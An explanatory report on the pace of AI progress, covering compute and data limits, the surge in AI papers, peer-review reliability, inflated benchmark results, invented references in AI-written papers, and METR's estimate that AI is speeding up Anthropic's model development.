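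The computing power used in the largest training runs grows faster than the supply of chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grows at that rate and the largest run grows fivefold a year, the run's share doubles every year. A share of 2% would become 64% in five years. Epoch AI expects that leading companies can outgrow the overall supply for only a few years.

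Companies have also used more compute by training models for longer, and the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods become available in the meantime. It expects leading models to reach that limit around 2027.

Electricity and construction are less of an obstacle in the short term. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and training uses 40% of that, the site could complete about 5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, ten times as many as Grok 4 needed. Meta's Hyperion site should reach 3.7 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. At that rate, the capacity of the largest site would only about double each year, so fivefold annual growth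 would probably require companies to spread training over several sites. A one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years.

Text for training could also run short. The Longterm Wiki cites an Epoch AI estimate of about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of good public text, which developers would use up between 2026 and 2032. Developers can have models write more text, but Patel and Han did not test how well that works and consider it a crucial open question. Reinforcement learning depends less on existing text because a model can generate its own attempts at a problem.

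Epoch AI thinks the current trends can continue through 2030. That is plausible for the next two or three years, because companies have already ordered many of the chips and buildings for them, but less so for the end of the period. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues expect that algorithmic progress would slow too, because its largest gains have needed ever more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is more optimistic. It suggests that researchers may have favoured methods that work best at large scale because budgets kept growing, and that they could look for different methods if budgets stopped growing.

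## The growth of AI publications and what each paper adds

Better algorithms come from research, and papers are the easiest part of research to count. The number of AI papers has grown enormously since the 1980s, but a count gives a paper on a minor variation of a known method the same weight as the paper that introduced the Transformer.

### Publication counts since the 1980s

The conference now called NeurIPS, which specialises in neural networks and machine learning, has the closest thing to a single series of AI papers from the 1980s to the present. It published 90 papers from its first meeting in 1987 and accepted 5,290 for its main track in 2025, so the number doubled about every six and a half years.

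The first edition of Stanford University's AI Index, in 2017, found that the yearly number of papers in AI as a whole had grown more than ninefold since 1996. The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts about 102,000 AI papers in 2013, the first year of its series, and 258,000 in 2024, with growth of only 6.3% in the final year. Such totals depend heavily on the database and on the software used to identify AI papers. The 2023 edition used a different database and counted almost 500,000 papers for 2021.

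Conference submissions have since risen much faster. *算力之外的博弈* (陈, 2026), a Chinese report on the machine learning conference ICML, gives 23,918 submissions for 2026, up from 12,107 a year earlier. A tally that the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) shared puts submissions to another conference, ICLR, at about 60,000 for 2027, more than in all previous years combined.

| Series | Fields covered | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
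|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year, AI Index | AI only | 102,000 (2013) | 258,000 (2024) |
| NeurIPS submissions | Mostly AI | 3,240 (2017) | 21,575 (2025) |
| ICML submissions | AI only | 12,107 (2025) | 23,918 (2026) |
| ICLR submissions | AI only | 67 (2013) | about 60,000 (2027) |
| arXiv submissions per month | All fields on arXiv | 20,569 (September 2024) | 42,152 (October 2026) |

Conference acceptance is weak evidence that the extra papers are good, because a conference that keeps its acceptance rate constant publishes twice as many papers when submissions double, whether or not the research has improved. ICML submissions about doubled from 2025 to 2026, and the conference accepted almost the same share (26.56% in 2026), so it accepted about twice as many papers (roughly 6,350).

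### arXiv's limit on submissions

arXiv is a free website where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. It covers physics, mathematics and several other subjects as well as computer science, so its monthly totals are not counts of AI papers. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives 9,869 submissions for September 2016, 20,569 for September 2024 and 40,363 for September 2026. The first doubling took nearly eight years and the second took two.

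The number of AI papers grew fastest. According to the biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026), submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, rose more than sixfold in those two years. Some news coverage gave this figure for all of computer science. The cs.AI count also misses many AI papers that appear in neighbouring categories, such as machine learning or computer vision.

On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone, in every field, to two new submissions a month. Rejected papers count towards the limit, since volunteer moderators must read them too. Boboris called the rule a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation. According to Gault (2026), arXiv complained that AI tools make it easy to flood the site with thin papers on narrow topics or several papers cut from one study. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small group of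 authors was taking up much of the moderators' time and delaying everyone else's papers.

The limit did not stop the growth in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4% more than in September. Doubling every two years is about 2.9% growth a month, so October shows no sign of a slowdown, although submissions might have risen more without the limit. The limit might have little effect because it doesn't restrict growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each. It also applies only to the person who submits, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

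Avasthi objects that the limit makes the amount of science on the record depend on the moderators' spare time instead of on how much science people are doing. Avasthi describes the rule fairly but assumes that more submissions mean more science.

### Research productivity

Economists have a measure that separates the two. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define it as

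research productivity = rate of progress / research effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" usually measures progress as a percentage growth rate. It measures research effort as an effective number of researchers, calculated by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker. Its best-known case is Moore's law, which by 2014 took 18 times as much research effort to sustain as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to an eighteenth of its earlier level. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

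Suppose that the number of researchers in a field doubles every two years while a capability index rises by a constant 10 points a year:

| Year | Researchers | Progress per year | Progress per 1,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 2,000 | 10 points | 5 points |
| 4 | 4,000 | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| 10 | 32,000 | 10 points | 0.3 points |

Research productivity halves every two years, yet progress has not slowed. If each step needs more work than the last, progress will slow once the field can no longer recruit or spend at the same rate.

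The result also depends on how progress is measured. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years. The horizon's growth rate is constant, so productivity by Bloom's definition halves every two years. But the number of hours added to the horizon each year quadruples every two years, so the hours added per researcher double. Bloom's definition suits economists, who care about growth rates, but it's less clear that it suits AI, because nobody knows whether a tenfold longer time horizon is worth ten times as much or only a fixed amount more.

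Tamay Besiroglu's *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) applied the approach to machine learning and found falling research productivity in areas such as computer vision. Spending since then also suggests falling productivity. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, while the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year. Stewart reported that the index's steady rise was continuing in October 2026. If training cost is used as a measure of effort, progress per dollar falls by about 70% a year.

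Dividing progress by papers gives a similar result, but it means much less. Over two years, cs.AI submissions have grown sixfold while the index has kept rising at the same pace as before, so progress per paper has fallen to about a sixth. Papers are a product of research, not a measure of the effort behind it, and they have become easier to write. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. If writing up a result takes half as long, the same people can publish more without their research getting better or worse.

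### Whether large fields still change their minds

In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to study what happens to new ideas when a field grows. In large fields, citations went disproportionately to papers that were already famous, and the list of the most cited papers changed little from year to year. In electrical engineering, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it produced 100,000.

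Chu and Evans suggest that readers who face too many papers fall back on well-known ones. A new paper then attracts attention mainly if readers can easily relate it to existing work, and one with an unfamiliar idea may never find enough readers for the idea to spread. The causation could also partly run the other way, since dependable, settled methods make a field attractive to join.

AI is a difficult test of this theory. The field produces far more than 100,000 papers a year, and its citations do seem to have settled. In 2025, *Nature* ranked the Microsoft paper behind the 2015 ImageNet contest winner as the most cited of the century. The Transformer is nine years old and still dominates language modelling. Yet AI's abilities have improved faster since 2024 than before. Settled citations do not show that the field has stalled, because researchers can keep citing the same few papers while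 making rapid progress with their methods. But settled citations may still mean that the field is neglecting a better alternative to the Transformer.

### Whether papers have become less disruptive

The sociologists Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) tried to detect whether new papers replace older work or merely build on it. *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* uses an index based on how later authors cite a paper. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors should cite it without also citing the works in its reference list. The index is

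(*F* − *B*)/(*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite only the new paper, *B* is the number that cite both it and something on its reference list, and *R* is the number that cite only something on the list. With *F* = 6, *B* = 2 and *R* = 2, the index is 4/10, or 0.4. It can range from −1, for a paper that everyone cites alongside its sources, to 1.

Across 45 million papers, the average disruption index fell by more than 90% in every broad field between 1945 and 2010, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant. Adding many ordinary papers lowers a field's average even if the number of important ones doesn't fall.

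Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that much of the fall comes from gaps in the database. If a paper's reference list is missing, *B* and *R* are both zero, so any citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Older papers are more likely to have missing lists. Suppose papers with complete records always average 0.05. If 20% of an early year's papers lack references, the overall average is 0.24. If only 5% of a later year's papers lack them, the average is just under 0.10, a fall of about 60% even though science has not changed.

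Park and colleagues replied in 2025 that a meaningful decline remains after they leave out papers without references. They may well be right, but this decline is far smaller than the one that made their study famous. Alexander Petersen and colleagues raised the further problem that reference lists have grown longer. An author who cites more papers is more likely to cite both a new paper and one of its sources, which lowers the index even if the new paper is just as original.

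The index is of little use for studying the recent growth in AI papers. Park and colleagues count citations over the five years after publication, so papers from 2022 onwards do not yet have complete scores.

### Studies of AI papers

In *Forecasting the Future of Artificial Intelligence with Machine Learning-Based Link Prediction in an Exponentially Growing Knowledge Network* (2023), Mario Krenn and colleagues found that the monthly number of AI and machine learning papers on arXiv was doubling about every 23 months. They also extracted some 64,000 concepts from 143,000 papers and linked two concepts whenever they appeared together in a title or abstract. Competing teams then predicted which unlinked concepts researchers would combine in the next few years.

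The best programs did much better than chance, mostly by using simple features of the network, such as how many links each concept already had. So much of the growth in AI papers seems to consist of fairly predictable combinations of popular topics. The results of those combinations can be harder to predict. Many people could have guessed that someone would apply reinforcement learning to language models, but far fewer could have said how well it would work.

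*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it. Hao and colleagues used a language model to identify natural-science papers that relied on AI methods. Scientists who used these methods published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered a range of topics that was almost 5% narrower. The difference in output doesn't prove that AI made scientists more productive, because productive scientists may be quicker to adopt new tools. The narrowing is modest, but AI tools could plausibly cause it because they work best where plenty of data already exist.

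### Why paper counts mislead about AI

The AI literature increasingly understates industry's role, because the organisations that build the best systems publish little about how they do it. This is a bigger problem in AI than in most sciences. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, design, training data and training compute. According to Stanford HAI, industry wrote 11.5% of AI papers in 2024, and the number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Yet industry produced over 90% of notable frontier models in 2025, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*.

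The figure of six somewhat exaggerates the retreat, because the index puts papers that companies write with universities in a separate category. Google alone contributed to seven of the 100 papers in 2024. Citation rankings for recent years also change as citations accumulate. Still, a discovery about training a leading model may never appear in any count.

Publication counts also mislead because a few results produce most of the gains. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two ideas account for most of the improvement in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, while researchers published well over a million AI papers. Publishing many papers may have been the only way to find those two ideas, since nobody knew in advance which papers would matter. But doubling the number of papers doubles the expected number of major results only if the new papers are as good as the old ones, and splitting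 one study into two papers adds almost nothing to the chance of another Transformer.

Faster publication can make good ideas harder to find, because readers and reviewers have no more time than before. The machine learning journal TMLR introduced yearly submission limits per author in June 2026 because its submissions were growing rapidly.

### Scientists' growing backlog of untested ideas

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) examined what scientists do with the time AI saves them. The study, from Google, Google DeepMind and a research group at MIT, includes a survey of 637 scientists in the US and the UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

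A laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and can test eight adds two to its backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses to twenty but the laboratory can still test only eight, the backlog grows by twelve a month. This pattern fits the scientists' answers in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, where about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

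Checking the AI's output also takes up some of the saved time. Among the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. The average of seven hours is more likely too high than too low, because the survey recruited people through online panels, which may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI, and because people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves.

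Even taken at face value, the reported time saving is too small to explain the growth in papers. If work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 33 hours, a scientist can do about 21% more of it, but arXiv's submissions doubled in two years. The survey covers different people than arXiv does, and some of arXiv's growth must come from new authors, but a gap this large suggests that the average paper now contains less work.

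The backlog should matter less in fields where testing is easy. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, whereas a biologist who predicts what a protein does has to make the protein and test it in a living system. An AI that produces a thousand conjectures overnight is therefore much more useful to a mathematician than to a biologist who can run ten experiments a month.

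## How reliable published AI results are

AI conferences choose papers by peer review. Usually three or more researchers read and score each submission, and a more senior researcher, the area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Luck has a substantial effect on these decisions, though employers and other researchers often treat acceptance as a mark of quality.

### Two committees judging the same papers

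The organisers of NeurIPS have twice measured the role of luck in peer review by giving about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) looks back on the experiment that Cortes and Lawrence ran in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger one from 2021.

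| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 49% | 50.6% |

If two committees each accept a share *p* of papers at random, they disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*). In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so random selection would have led them to disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed less often, but they were closer to chance than to full agreement. They agreed mostly on what to reject. Of the 401 acceptances they made between them, 203 were for papers the other committee rejected.

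The 23% disagreement rate is probably a little low, because it includes 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews, and counts them as agreement. Without them, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%. That figure is probably too high, since both committees would have rejected many of the withdrawn papers.

Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the area chairs why they had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the chairs called the paper borderline. Sometimes experts differed about a paper's value. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. These cases matter most for reliability because they show that a flawed paper can be accepted if it happens to be assigned to reviewers who miss the flaw.

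Neither experiment can show which committee was right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers for having long reference lists would agree perfectly and still choose badly. So they checked how often other researchers had cited the 2014 papers seven years later. Review scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05), and a weak but significant one among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere (0.22). One rejected paper had more citations than all but two accepted papers.

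Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers and bad at spotting good ones. That seems broadly right, but accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and this narrow range weakens any correlation with citations. Also, citations measure influence, and a wrong result can be influential.

Reviewing doesn't seem to have become much more random as the field has grown. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public ICLR scores to estimate how often two committees would disagree. Submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, but the estimate stayed at 20–25% with no clear trend. When Huang tested the method on NeurIPS 2021, it gave 21.9% instead of the actual 26.6%, so the ICLR figures may also be too low.

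### Reviewing load and AI-written reviews

Each reviewer's workload has grown far less than the number of papers. Most reviewers at NeurIPS 2014 handled four papers. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 people wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each, according to ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process*, and main-track reviewers at ICML 2026 wrote about 5.2 each. Conferences have kept up by recruiting many more reviewers. For example, ICML requires qualified authors to review other submissions. The average reviewer is therefore probably less experienced than in 2014. Some reviewers have also had a language model do the work for them.

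Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, estimated that AI wrote 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews in full. Pangram sells the detector that Emi used, so it has an interest in the result, but the detector didn't label any reviews from 2022 as fully AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave higher scores on average. Emi thinks these reviewers left the judgement to the model as well as the writing, but people who don't bother to write a review may be more generous anyway.

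*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that gives better evidence on whether rules on reviewers' use of AI affect decisions and scores. The trial covered 16,877 papers whose authors allowed reviewers to use AI for limited purposes, such as polishing text. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to a complete ban. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical.

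However, the trial compared two rules rather than actual AI use, and many reviewers broke the ban. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. A detector classed only 59% of the sampled reviews of the randomly moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for papers where the rules allowed some AI use. Because the two groups differed by only 22 percentage points, any effect of AI on scores would appear at roughly a fifth of its true size, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

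AI reviews aren't necessarily worse than human ones. In 2026, another conference, AAAI, provided reviews labeled as AI-written alongside human reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that survey respondents preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors, but also thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors themselves.

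### Claimed improvements under equal conditions

Most AI papers present a new method and report that it beats older ones. Authors have a strong reason to tune their own method carefully and much less reason to tune the older ones. Other researchers have to rerun all the methods under the same conditions to find out how much of a claimed gain is real.

In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach tried to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommender systems, which suggest products or films. All 18 came from leading conferences, but the researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, often beat six of the seven. The seventh clearly beat the simple methods but didn't consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

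Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim also found, in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), that most of the reported progress in metric learning disappeared when every method used the same network and tuning procedure. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and papers had reported large gains over methods from 2006. Some of those papers had used a stronger network for the new method than for the old one, or had chosen settings by looking at test results.

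In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. Those that helped were mainly small changes or ones developed in the same codebase. Narang's team mostly kept the training settings fixed, so some changes might have done better with settings tuned for them, but a gain that depends on one group's code and settings is of little use to anyone else.

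These studies are several years old, but the problem has continued with reasoning models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested methods for improving small models with reinforcement learning and found that most gains were far smaller than originally reported. One popular test, the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, has only 30 questions, so a single lucky answer adds 3.3 percentage points. Luck of this size can't explain the gains of the leading models, which have gone from failing most hard mathematics problems to solving nearly all of them.

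Companies can also benefit from luck by testing many versions of a model and publishing the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but this bias arises whenever a company can choose which result to publish.

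### Data leakage

A test is only informative if the model hasn't already seen the answers. Data leakage occurs when information from the test gets into training. For example, a hospital's X-ray collection may include several images of the same patient, some in the training set and some in the test set. If 30% of test images have such a near-copy and the model gets all of those right, while it gets 70% of the others right, its measured accuracy is

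0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%.

The hospital would then expect 79% on new patients and get 70%.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined studies that predicted civil wars. Several had claimed that complex machine learning models were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors.

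These were mostly papers by scientists who apply machine learning in other fields, so the count doesn't give an error rate for AI research itself. But language models have a similar problem, because their training text may include test questions posted online. The usual defence is to keep test questions private, as Epoch AI does with part of FrontierMath.

Leakage and overtuning inflate scores, but the progress may still be real. The ImageNet systems, for example, lost accuracy on the Berkeley researchers' new photographs, yet those that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones too. The published scores were too high, but the ranking, and therefore the improvement over time, was mostly right.

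### Mistakes in papers and attempts to reproduce them

AI tools can now check thousands of papers for mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to search 2,500 published AI papers for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or tables that contradict the text. The average number of mistakes found per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Most were minor, but 31% of the NeurIPS papers contained at least one that might affect how a reader interprets the results.

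People confirmed 263 of 316 mistakes that the checker flagged, or 83%. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers planted. If both rates hold generally, the overall average of 4.7 flagged mistakes per paper implies about 6.5 real ones (4.7 × 0.83/0.60). The rise over time is less certain than this estimate, because the researchers didn't show that the checker is equally accurate on papers from every year. Longer appendices don't explain the rise, since it also appears in the first ten pages alone.

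A paper with a few wrong formulas can still have a sound main result, and the most direct check is to run the experiment again. *RECLAIM* (2026) had AI agents try to reproduce machine learning papers. The best agent tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41% of papers that came with code, data and a trained model, 27% when it had to train the model itself, and 12% when it had no code. An agent may fail on a paper that someone else could reproduce, so these percentages are lower limits. The gap between 41% and 12% suggests that publishing code helps a great deal, although researchers who publish their code may also be more careful.

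### Papers written with AI

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied how scientists' output changed when they began writing with AI. They trained a detector to distinguish abstracts written before ChatGPT from versions of them that a language model had rewritten, and counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract it flagged. Adopters then posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on the biology site bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN, which covers mainly social science, than similar authors who had not adopted AI.

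The arXiv figure excludes the core AI fields, whose rapid growth would have distorted the comparison. It also doesn't prove that AI caused the increase, because researchers entering a productive period post more papers, which gives the detector more chances to flag one. Even if AI caused the whole increase, a 36% rise for every author would not explain a doubling of arXiv submissions in two years. But the data end in June 2024, before models could run experiments and draft whole papers, so the effect may well be larger now.

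Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing is no longer a good sign of a paper's quality. More complex writing, measured by the length of sentences and words, went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal, so it holds within AI research too. Elaborate prose was a rough guide to the care behind a paper when it took time and skill to write, but now anyone can produce it in seconds.

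Newer measurements show AI text spreading to the technical core of papers. *SnapJudge* (2026) classed 17.6% of sampled proofs in arXiv papers from August 2026 as AI-generated, using a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.008% of proofs from before ChatGPT. *MELD* (2026), however, reports that the share its detector flagged in arXiv's main AI category fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. Researchers may have used AI less, but it seems more likely that the text became harder for such detectors to recognise.

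An invented reference is a much clearer sign of carelessness than AI-written text, which can be correct. A mathematician, for example, may prefer to have a model write up a proof. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. To estimate how many were invented, they subtracted the rate of unmatched titles before language models from the later rate. By August 2025, about 0.39% of references in arXiv papers were invented. They estimate nearly 147,000 invented references in 2025 across the four collections they studied. Most of the affected papers contained only a few, so the problem isn't limited to a small number of fraudulent authors.

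Existing checks catch few invented references. About 79% of those submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, and 85% of those in a sample of biology preprints remained in the published journal versions. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found 100 invented references in 53 of them, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference. ICLR now rejects any submission with a confirmed invented reference.

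Fake references are among the easiest faults to detect in a paper, so reviewers who miss them are unlikely to notice when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Only about 1% of NeurIPS papers contain fake references, though, and the experiments in those papers can still be sound.

### Whether weak papers do much harm

More weak submissions can make strong papers harder to find, even if just as many strong papers are accepted. Suppose reviewers accept 60% of strong papers and 15% of weak ones. With 100 strong and 900 weak submissions, they accept 60 strong papers and 135 weak ones. If the number of weak submissions doubles, they still accept 60 strong papers, but also 270 weak ones. A reader then has to go through 5.5 accepted papers on average to find a strong one, up from 3.25.

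False claims therefore mainly waste time, and how much this slows progress depends on who is reading. A company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to train a model can afford to test a published idea first and drop it if it fails, while a doctoral student with two graphics cards may lose half a year to a false claim. The harm would also grow if busier reviewers became less accurate, because they would then start rejecting strong papers, but Huang's estimates show no clear sign of that up to 2025.

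Some results are also more reliable than anything the field could produce in the 1980s. When a proof is written in Lean, a computer checks every step, so gaps don't slip past a reviewer. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis. Once they have, the result is equally reliable whether a person or an AI wrote the proof.

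Most AI papers make claims that proof checkers can't verify, such as that one training method works better than another. Public code and private tests are the closest substitutes for proof checking, and they are much weaker. But over half of the mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues found were in formulas and mathematics, where automatic checking works best. Their checker also proposed a correct fix for 76% of the mistakes it identified. If authors ran such tools before submitting, AI could remove many of the errors that rushed, AI-assisted writing adds.

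The number of AI papers is a poor measure of progress in AI. It has risen partly because more people work in the field and partly because papers have become easier to write, and many of the improvements they report shrink or vanish when someone else tests them. Private benchmarks and machine-checked proofs, which don't depend on how many papers are published, do show rapid progress.

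## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Companies that build AI also use it heavily in their own research. If AI helps them build the next model sooner, and that model helps even more, progress could accelerate well beyond recent trends. People usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, though they apply the term to anything from ordinary coding help to an AI that designs its successor alone.

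Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up work. It depends on which work is measured, and people often quote one measure as if it were another. Suppose an engineer spends half the week coding and AI makes coding five times as fast. The week's work then takes 0.5 + 0.5/5 = 0.6 weeks, so the uplift is 5 for coding but only about 1.7 for the engineer's work as a whole. Progress on an AI company's models may speed up by even less, because quickly written experiments still have to wait for chips and part of the progress comes from larger training runs.

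### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis.

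Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score.

| Analysis | Rate since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
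|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

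METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It subjectively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. The main estimate is that the pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, so AI by itself would have raised it to about 1.7 times. Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

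Outsiders can't check most of this and have to rely largely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since a list of what works in training would be valuable to a competitor. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

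METR has nonetheless disagreed with Anthropic. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the unpublished version, the central estimate was only just under two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

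### Other explanations for the faster progress

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from scaling up reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done earlier, rather than from AI assistance. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the industry-wide speed-up of 2024 was a speed-up of OpenAI's models. It came with reasoning models, and nobody credited it to coding agents, which were then too weak to help much. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance explained this second change, the industry's best models should arguably have sped up twice and now be improving at four times the original rate, but they are not.

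This is a serious alternative to METR's explanation, and the public data don't rule it out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the scores of unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Those scores make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, but OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 lasted too. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter either, because a company can move chips from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing its total compute. METR itself thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It argues that AI has since become the main cause, based on evidence it could not publish.

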